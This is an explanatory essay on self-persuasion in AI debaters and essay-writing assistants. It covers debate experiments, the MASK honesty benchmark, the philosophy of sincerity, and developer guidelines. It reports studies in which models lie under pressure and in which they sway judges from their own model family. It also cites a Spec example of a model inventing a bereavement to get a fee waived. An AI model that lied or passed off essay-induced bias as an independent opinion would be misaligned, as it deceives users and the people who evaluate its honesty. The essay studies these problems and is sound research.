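### Arguing with and against a prior view

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a debater's prior view matters. The researchers started with 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times, reworded it, and kept the 145 that each model answered consistently. The models then debated in pairs, arguing both sides, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

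The researchers summarised the verdicts as Elo ratings, a system familiar from chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the chance that debater 1 wins is

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

All four models were rated higher when they argued for the answer they had given beforehand. But when GPT-5-chat compared individual arguments by the same model, it more often judged the arguments against the model's usual answer to be clearer, more relevant and better supported.

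The higher ratings may depend more on the side being argued than on the debater's view of it. For example, one question was whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. A model arguing against cheating is probably defending its prior view, but it also has the easier case and a judge that probably agrees. In debates where both models spoke at the same time, the judge picked the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model was defending it. A better test would compare how often the same side wins when argued by a model that favours it and by one that opposes it.

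If believing a case helps a debater argue it, self-persuasion could make the correct answer less likely to win. The debater with the correct answer may already have favoured it, leaving less room for its view to move than its opponent's. Suppose that debater's rating is 100 points higher than its opponent's, which gives it a 64% chance of winning. That chance doesn't change if self-persuasion adds 50 points to both ratings, but it falls to 57% if only the opponent gains 50 points.

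Carro and colleagues didn't ask the debaters for their views again after the debates, so we don't know whether arguing changed those views. They found that models often chose to argue against their prior view when the prompt described a judge who disagreed with it, and rarely did so without that description. So even a side that a model freely chooses is poor evidence of what it would say in a fresh context.

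### Confidence that rises on both sides

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions. Each model wrote an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The researchers ran 60 debates under each of four conditions.

| Average stated chance of winning (%) | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech | Debates ending with both sides above 75% |
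|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Copies that could see each other's estimates | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so average confidence in winning across both sides should be 50%. It started above 50% in three of the four conditions and rose in all four. College debaters are overconfident too, averaging about 65% in a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite.

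The models estimated their chances of winning, not whether their side was right, so this may not be self-persuasion. A model can expect to win because it thinks it argues well, even if it thinks the motion is wrong. The tournament study avoided this problem by asking debaters about the debates in other rooms. Prasad and Nguyen also took their first estimate after the opening speech, so they couldn't measure the effect of writing that speech.

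The order of the speeches may explain some of the confidence. Each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round. After the final speech, it could see three of its own speeches and only two of its opponent's. A well-calibrated debater would allow for the missing speech, but a model could fail to do so without having come to believe its case. To test this, researchers could give the same incomplete transcript to a copy of the model in a fresh context, say that others wrote both sides' speeches, and ask who will win. If the debater were more confident than the copy, the difference would come from its role.

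Whatever the cause, a judge shouldn't use a debater's confidence as a guide to who is right. Other kinds of multi-model debate have a similar problem. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence in the second round correlated strongly with confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with correctness (0.10). *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that one Qwen model was 4.2 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones when it reviewed its work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident when it debated.

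### Conceding and judging

A debater defending a false position could help the judge by conceding. If arguing has made the model favour its side, it may keep defending it for too long. Researchers often rule concessions out, however. In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues used prompts that told debaters not to concede or abandon their stance, so a debater's persistence was not evidence of its view.

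Models can also give in too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) found that models defended correct answers less as a debate went on, and recommends stopping after two or three rounds. Self-persuasion would have the opposite effect, since each round gives a model another chance to argue its own case. The tendency to agree with the other debater may be stronger than self-persuasion in these debates.

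Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separated what models said about each other's arguments from the positions they held. Groups of two or three models, none assigned a side, answered 50 opinion questions and then discussed them under instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the group, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet models' initial and final answers matched in over 92% of comparisons.

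Models changed their stated positions much more often after the debates run by Geng and colleagues than in Qian's study. Geng and colleagues told each model to take a side and convince the other. But the two studies also used different models and questions, and Qian's models could see their initial answers throughout, which may have kept them from changing position. A single experiment comparing assigned and freely chosen sides would show whether the assignment matters.

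Using a debater as the judge in the same context is riskier, because its earlier arguments could tilt the verdict towards its side. A fresh context removes the debater's role, but the judge still has to read the speeches, and a model may be especially good at persuading models from its own family. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Claude Opus was more effective at changing the verdicts of its own family than those of other families, by 15 to 57 percentage points in most conditions. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller and less consistent effect. The paper calls this "self-persuasion", but the term there means one model persuading another from the same family. A judge from a different family would be safer.

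### An essay, then a request for the model's real opinion

The same problem can arise in an ordinary chat. Suppose a student asks an assistant for 600 words in favour of higher tuition fees, without mentioning that she is undecided. The assistant writes about better laboratories, smaller classes and more scholarships. She then asks what it really thinks. In a fresh chat it would rate higher fees 3 out of 9, but with the essay in its context it might say that, on balance, a moderate rise is justified.

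She can't tell how much of this answer comes from the essay. The word "really" may not help much, since GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted toward the position in its essays even when Lehr and colleagues told it to ignore the essays and give its true attitude. The assistant may also have taken her request for the essay as a sign that she favours higher fees. Declining to take a side after the essay could be equally misleading if the assistant would have opposed higher fees in a fresh context.

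She may treat the answer as a second opinion. Suppose, as an invented example, that she thinks there is a 40% chance that higher fees would help students, and that in a fresh context the model endorses such policies 70% of the time when they would help and 30% when they wouldn't. Its endorsement should raise her estimate to 61%. But if writing a favourable essay raises those rates to 85% and 60%, the same endorsement should raise her estimate only to 49%. If she doesn't know this and moves to 61%, she has counted the essay's influence as independent evidence.

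### What might help

A fresh context is the most reliable remedy. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested several ways of removing the influence of an earlier conversation in which a user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question. The experiment used seven small open-weight models and two sets of questions, for 14 pairs of model and question set. A pair counted as restored only if its accuracy and answer probabilities were close to those in a clean conversation.

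| Attempted remedy | Pairs restored, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Keep the conversation but retract the claim, instruct the model to disregard it, or ask the model to check itself | 2–3 |
| Replace the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replace it with a reconstruction of the facts of the task | 12 |
| Delete the part containing the pressure | 14 |

The result in the last row is almost guaranteed, because deleting the pressure leaves the model with almost the same input as in the clean conversation. The first row is more informative and suggests that telling a model to forget its essay will often fail, although larger models may do better, and the pressure here came from a user, not from the model's own writing. Adding trustworthy evidence while keeping the conversation raised accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, but that evidence came from the answer key, and the student has no answer key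 for whether fees should rise.

Even in a fresh context, the essay's arguments can still influence the model if she pastes the essay in, since Cummins and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings followed essays it hadn't written. If she wants feedback on the essay, she can at least leave out who wrote it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a new session without telling the model that it produced the work, which may reduce its preference for its own text.

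**Asking for the model's opinion before the essay** gives the student an answer the essay can't have affected. She should rely on that answer even if the later one differs. Agreement between the two answers doesn't prove the essay had no effect, because Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to an answer they can see. Nobody seems to have tested whether giving an opinion first keeps an assigned essay from changing a model's later rating.

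**Arguing both sides** has some indirect support. Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to think about why they would win and also to "explicitly consider why your opponent could win". Their stated chance of winning rose by only 3 points during the debate, from 67% to 70%, compared with 10 or 11 points in most of the other conditions. But they were still overconfident, and they were asked about winning, not about whether their position was right. If a model writes an essay for each side, the one written last might have more influence. A researcher would have to try both orders and compare the resulting ratings with the model's usual answer.

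**Disclosing the assignment** to the model seems less promising, because the chat already shows that the student asked for one side. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted less when Lehr and colleagues demanded a particular essay than when they offered a choice, but the ratings still moved in the essay's direction. Making the assignment explicit may therefore weaken the essay's influence without removing it. Disclosure could help the student more. If the assistant adds that the essay may have influenced its opinion and suggests asking again in a new chat, the student knows not to treat that opinion as independent.

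Developers could also keep a debater's view separate from its speeches. *Belief Engine* (2026) describes a debater with a separate program that calculates its position on a proposition by adding up the strength of the recorded arguments for and against that proposition. One setting controls how much the starting arguments count, and another controls how much arguments from the debate count. Researchers can then trace a change of position to particular arguments. The program would still become biased if it recorded every point from an assigned speech as new evidence, so it would have to exclude those points or search just as thoroughly for replies to them.

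### People who write with an opinionated assistant

A person can also write a one-sided text without being assigned a side, if the software she uses suggests what to write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. The assistant's slant affected both the opinions in the posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

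The posts alone don't show that anyone changed their mind, since a hurried writer might accept a suggestion she disagrees with. The survey is better evidence because writers answered it without the assistant's suggestions. But their opinions could have changed because they read the suggestions, built an argument around them, or saw the finished post as their own view. To separate these causes, researchers could show other people the same suggestions without asking them to write. Janis and King made a similar comparison in 1954 between speakers and a passive group.

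In 2024 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others also reported that biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes on societal issues. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier work in which suggestions influenced writers' opinions more when they were whole paragraphs. Longer suggestions contain more arguments but leave the writer less to compose, so one might expect them to have less effect if building the case oneself were the main cause. The result therefore fits ordinary persuasion somewhat better. *Reactive Writers* (2026) returns to the topic of social media to study how an opinionated assistant changes the way people find ideas and turn them into text.

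Such an assistant could become opinionated by accident, through context carry-over. If a student begins a report by asking for the case for higher fees, that section stays in the context while the assistant helps with the rest. The assistant's suggestions for a conclusion that is meant to be neutral might then favour higher fees, and the student might come to agree with them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning which side the assistant drafts first, then measuring the slant of its later suggestions and the writer's view some weeks afterwards.

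## Whether a view acquired by arguing an assigned side is honestly held

Suppose that Tom, a debater with no firm opinion on tuition fees, is assigned by lot to argue that universities should charge more. A week later he finds that he agrees with his own speech, and when a friend asks what he thinks, he says that fees should rise. The tournament studies suggest that random assignment shifts some debaters' views toward their assigned side, though the average shift is small.

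Asking whether Tom is honest could mean asking whether his speech was a lie, whether he means what he tells his friend, or whether he has good grounds for believing it. The answers can differ, because a sincere person may believe something for no good reason, and a liar may have excellent grounds for the belief he is hiding.

### Whether the speech was a lie

A common definition of lying is saying something one believes to be false, intending the listener to accept it as true. Tom wants to persuade the judge, but she knows that he drew his side, so she has no reason to take his word for it, much as Murphy's opponents said of tournament rounds. In this sense Tom asserts nothing in his own name, just as an actor who says "I killed the king" is not confessing. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi likens playing devil's advocate to playing Diplomacy, a board game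 whose players agree that they may say false things.

This defence covers only what the judge knows about. She knows that Tom didn't choose his conclusion, but she probably assumes that he didn't make up his figures. If he invents a study, he is lying, whichever side he drew. Anyone who posts a clip of the speech as Tom's own opinion deceives the people who watch it. The debaters of 1954 faced the same risk from being quoted.

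Philosophers disagree about whether they may publish papers defending claims they don't believe. This case is harder because nobody assigns them a side and readers usually don't know whether the author believes the thesis. In *Publishing Without Belief* (2019), Alexandra Plakias argues that publishing a claim one doesn't believe is not wrong in itself, and that its consequences aren't bad enough to rule it out. One reason to agree is that readers can check the arguments without knowing what the author thinks. But readers may take a paper as a sign that at least one well-informed person found its thesis credible, and they would then be misled. The author could prevent this by saying in the paper that they don't believe the thesis.

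Zach Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019) addresses a different worry. Able philosophers disagree so much that perhaps none of them should believe their controversial views, yet it seems insincere to defend a view without believing it. Barnett argues that a philosopher can sincerely hold the view that her own reasoning supports when she sets aside others' disagreement. Tom didn't meet even this weaker standard during the debate, because he was assigned his conclusion by lot before he had done any reasoning. He didn't need to meet it then, since his audience knew about the lot, but a week later he may well meet it.

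### Whether he means what he tells his friend

On the simplest account, a person is sincere if he believes what he says when he says it. Tom believes that fees should rise and says so, so by this standard he is honest, however he came to believe it. Many people get their politics from their parents, and we don't usually call them insincere for repeating those opinions.

One objection is that Tom may be wrong about what he believes. He may just recall the speech's phrases easily, and might hesitate if someone asked him to bet on the effects of higher fees. That is possible, but it casts doubt only on what Tom believes. The account still gives a sensible result once we know that.

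A more serious objection is that Tom doesn't say how he came to his view. His friend may assume that he has looked into both sides, when he has spent a quarter of an hour on one of them. He has stated his belief accurately but given her a false impression of how much weight it deserves. He could have avoided this by adding, "I had to argue for it last week, so I may be biased." If he stays silent because he wants her to agree with him, he wrongs her by misleading her, but he has still told her his real opinion.

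### Care in forming the belief

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams argues that truthfulness requires two virtues. *Sincerity* is saying what one believes, and *accuracy* is taking care to get one's beliefs right, which includes resisting wishful thinking and self-deception. If Tom enjoyed winning and never looked at the case against higher fees, he could be sincere and still fall short on accuracy.

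Tom wanted the case for higher fees to be good, which makes it harder to call him merely careless. A man who misreads a timetable and sends his friend to the wrong platform isn't dishonest, but he also had no wish for the train to leave from that platform. If von Hippel and Trivers are right that people believe their own case because belief makes them more convincing, Tom's sincerity helps make him persuasive. The problem is clearer with a lobbyist who deliberately talks himself into each new client's position so that he can speak sincerely to legislators. Few people would call him honest, even though he believes what he says every time.

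Tom didn't set out to convince himself, and he may not have been able to prevent it, since Melnikoff and Strohminger found that advocacy biased people who had been warned about the bias. It would be unfair to blame him for the first change in his opinion. But he then had a week to read the best case against higher fees, and it's reasonable to expect him to do so before recommending the policy to anyone. Whether he meets Williams's standard therefore depends mostly on what he did after the debate.

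### Learning that a lot caused the belief

Suppose Tom now reflects that if he had drawn the other side, he might be telling his friend that fees should stay where they are. The philosopher G. A. Cohen describes a similar thought about himself in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He had gone to Oxford instead of Harvard as a graduate student. Oxford students generally accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that depend on how the world is. Harvard students generally rejected it. Cohen found it disturbing that he probably accepted the distinction because he had studied at Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

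A random draw is even less connected with the merits of tuition fees than a university is with the merits of a philosophical thesis. But Tom can't conclude that he would believe the opposite if he had drawn the other side. Suppose 60% of debaters who draw the affirmative end up in favour of higher fees, compared with 50% of those who draw the negative. If the draw never pushes anyone away from the side they argue, then 10 of every 60 affirmative debaters who favour higher fees (one in six) do so because of the draw, and the other 50 would have favoured them anyway.

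In *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), Roger White is sceptical that the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it. Chance causes are often harmless. If a coin toss sends Tom to the library, where he reads last year's enrolment figures, his belief about enrolment is still well founded. He would have a reason to doubt it only if he learned something that made error more likely.

Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) argues that learning what influenced a belief should lower a person's confidence in it to the extent that the discovery gives her good reason, independent of that belief, to think she is mistaken. Tom has such a reason, because debaters who drew opposite sides of the same motion moved in opposite directions, and they can't all have moved towards the truth. He can't reply that he happened to draw the right side, because his grounds for thinking so are the arguments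 that the draw made him look for.

Independence also limits how much Tom has to doubt. If he had to set aside all his moral and political beliefs, he would have no basis for judging that he had probably made a mistake. But he only has to set aside his view on fees, so he can still consult the rest of what he knows, or someone who was assigned the negative side.

### Correcting for a one-sided search

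The lot also led Tom to research his assigned side, and he may have learned that several universities spent their extra fee income on scholarships for poorer students. If that's true, it is a reason in favour of higher fees regardless of why he went looking for it. On this view, his belief can be well founded as long as he allows for having looked only for evidence on one side.

The size of the correction can be large. Suppose Tom starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that higher fees are good policy, and his search turns up three good arguments for them. Even bad policies have some good arguments on their side, so assume that a search like his would find three in 90% of cases if higher fees are good policy and in 60% of cases if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, his estimate should become

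$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = 0.60$$

Now suppose he forgets how he found the arguments and assumes that an even-handed search turned up three for higher fees and none against. If such a search would produce that result 40% of the time for a good policy and 5% of the time for a bad one, he will put the chance that the policy is good at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The same three arguments would justify only mild support if he remembered how he found them.

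People probably cannot make this correction in their heads. Spamann's law students still favoured their assigned side after being reminded that predictions should be neutral. Tom would do better to do the search he skipped or swap notes with an opponent.

He could also overcorrect. A debater who has opposed higher fees for years has probably been noticing mostly arguments against them, and an assigned speech in favour may be the first time she has considered the other side fairly. Greenwald's students judged evidence more evenly when they expected to argue against their own view. If she then discounts everything she found because she was assigned to look for it, she returns to her old bias.

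This is the most convincing answer to whether Tom's belief is well founded, because it also explains why the draw matters. The draw determined which arguments he looked for, so his confidence should fall by as much as the arguments he missed would have lowered it.

### What the MASK benchmark can detect

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test language models for honesty by comparing what they state with what they believe, much as the simplest account of sincerity does with Tom. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples has a *pressure prompt*, which gives the model an incentive to say something false, for instance in a press statement. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of prompt, including requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods and to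 confirm a falsehood the model has just produced.

The researchers then ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, plus two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief. Another model extracts the claims so that a program can compare them. The response is a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie. A separate accuracy score measures whether the belief is true. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of examples, and the ten models with published figures ranged from 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2). These models are now old, but the results show why it helps to separate the two scores. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but also tended to lie more.

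Tom's speech wouldn't qualify for the benchmark. Ren and colleagues left out obvious role-play and questions on which people reasonably disagree. They also avoided prompts with claims of new evidence or a "well-researched thesis", because these might change the model's belief, and a statement that follows from a changed belief isn't a lie.

An assigned essay could change the belief in this way. Suppose a model writes an essay that gives a false figure for student debt, and later repeats the figure when a user asks for the facts. The method's score for that later answer would depend on where the researchers measure the belief.

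| Where researchers measure the belief | The essay changed answers in its own conversation only | Training on such essays changed answers everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Lie | Honest |
| Same conversation, after the essay | Honest | Honest |

Only one of the four combinations counts as a lie, and whether it should is debatable. If beliefs belong to the model as a whole, the model has contradicted what it believes. If they belong to the instance that wrote the essay, that instance has stated its present view, as Tom did to his friend. In the other three cases, the method finds a match but can't detect that the essay produced both of the things it matched.

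Self-persuasion could raise a model's honesty score. Suppose a debating model has the right belief about 80 out of 100 facts, and its speeches contradict 40 of those beliefs, so its honesty score is 60. After training on its own speeches, it believes 15 of the 40 falsehoods and gives inconsistent answers about another 10. Ren and colleagues don't count a statement as a lie when the model has no consistent belief, so only 15 lies remain and the score rises to 85, although the speeches are as false as before. Accuracy would fall from 80 to 55, so anyone who looks at both scores would notice the problem. Opinions about policy can't be scored for accuracy because there is no agreed truth, so researchers would have to compare the model's answers before and after training.

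One of the benchmark's checks gives some evidence of how often this happens. Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's responses with a message meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking it out of its assigned persona, and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had classed as clearly honest or clearly lying. Given how often it lied, it must have admitted at least about two-thirds of its lies, even though the false statement was still in the conversation. Writing a falsehood therefore doesn't usually make a model stand by it when the fact is easy to check. This fits with the Putin ratings, which the essays shifted by less than a point, too little to turn a "no" into a "yes".

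### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, applies honesty rules only to *sincere assertions*, meaning first-person claims that something is true. The rules don't cover *performative assertions*, which both parties know don't directly express the speaker's own views. When a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude isn't lying even if the essay doesn't reflect its considered view, though it may add a note saying so. By the same reasoning, Tom wasn't lying when he gave his speech.

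But the definition mentions only the two speakers, and an essay often has other readers. Ren and colleagues count a false press statement as a lie because it could deceive the public, even if the user who requested it knows it's false. Under the constitution, Claude hasn't lied to that user, and whether it should write the statement is a question about avoiding harm. Both approaches may lead a model to refuse, but if it complied, only the first would count the statement as a lie.

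A user who asks what Claude really thinks after it has written the essay is asking for a sincere assertion. Anthropic wants Claude to assert only what it believes and to express no more confidence than it has. It also says honesty is partly a matter of "continually tracking the truth and refusing to deceive yourself", which is close to what Williams calls accuracy. Anthropic's section on honesty doesn't discuss whether writing the essay might have changed the view Claude reports. If it has, Claude's answer could match its current view and still fail the requirement to base confidence on evidence. Claude may decline to share an opinion, but Anthropic considers a deliberately vague answer given to avoid controversy a breach of honesty.

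Anthropic also wants Claude to be careful about promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that a small nudge could affect society. Unlike a fixed opinion, a bias from assigned essays would push each user towards whichever side she had asked for, and so tend to confirm what people already wanted to argue.

OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a reorganisation around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that honesty and transparency together make up one of them. The 2025 version already allowed one-sided writing. Its rules, as listed in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, include "Do not lie" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", and users can explicitly override both.

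Under the current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear (Infobae, *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives the arguments of supporters and critics, while the bad one takes the Democratic side without saying so.

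The Spec also limits what a model may say to other people on a user's behalf. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. Unlike a debate judge, the airline's agent would not know that the claim might be made up.

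These rules are fairly clear about the student who asks for an essay in favour of higher fees and then asks for the model's opinion. Only her first message explicitly asks for one side, so the slant should end with the essay. But a rule against guessing what she wants to hear may not be enough to keep the slant out of the model's opinion, because context carry-over can bias the answer even if the model makes no such guess. OpenAI also says that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

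Infobae reports another example from the Spec that may be more useful here. A model helping someone compare job offers can use priorities she mentioned earlier, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets her correct them. An assistant that warned the student about its essay's possible influence would be following the same rule.
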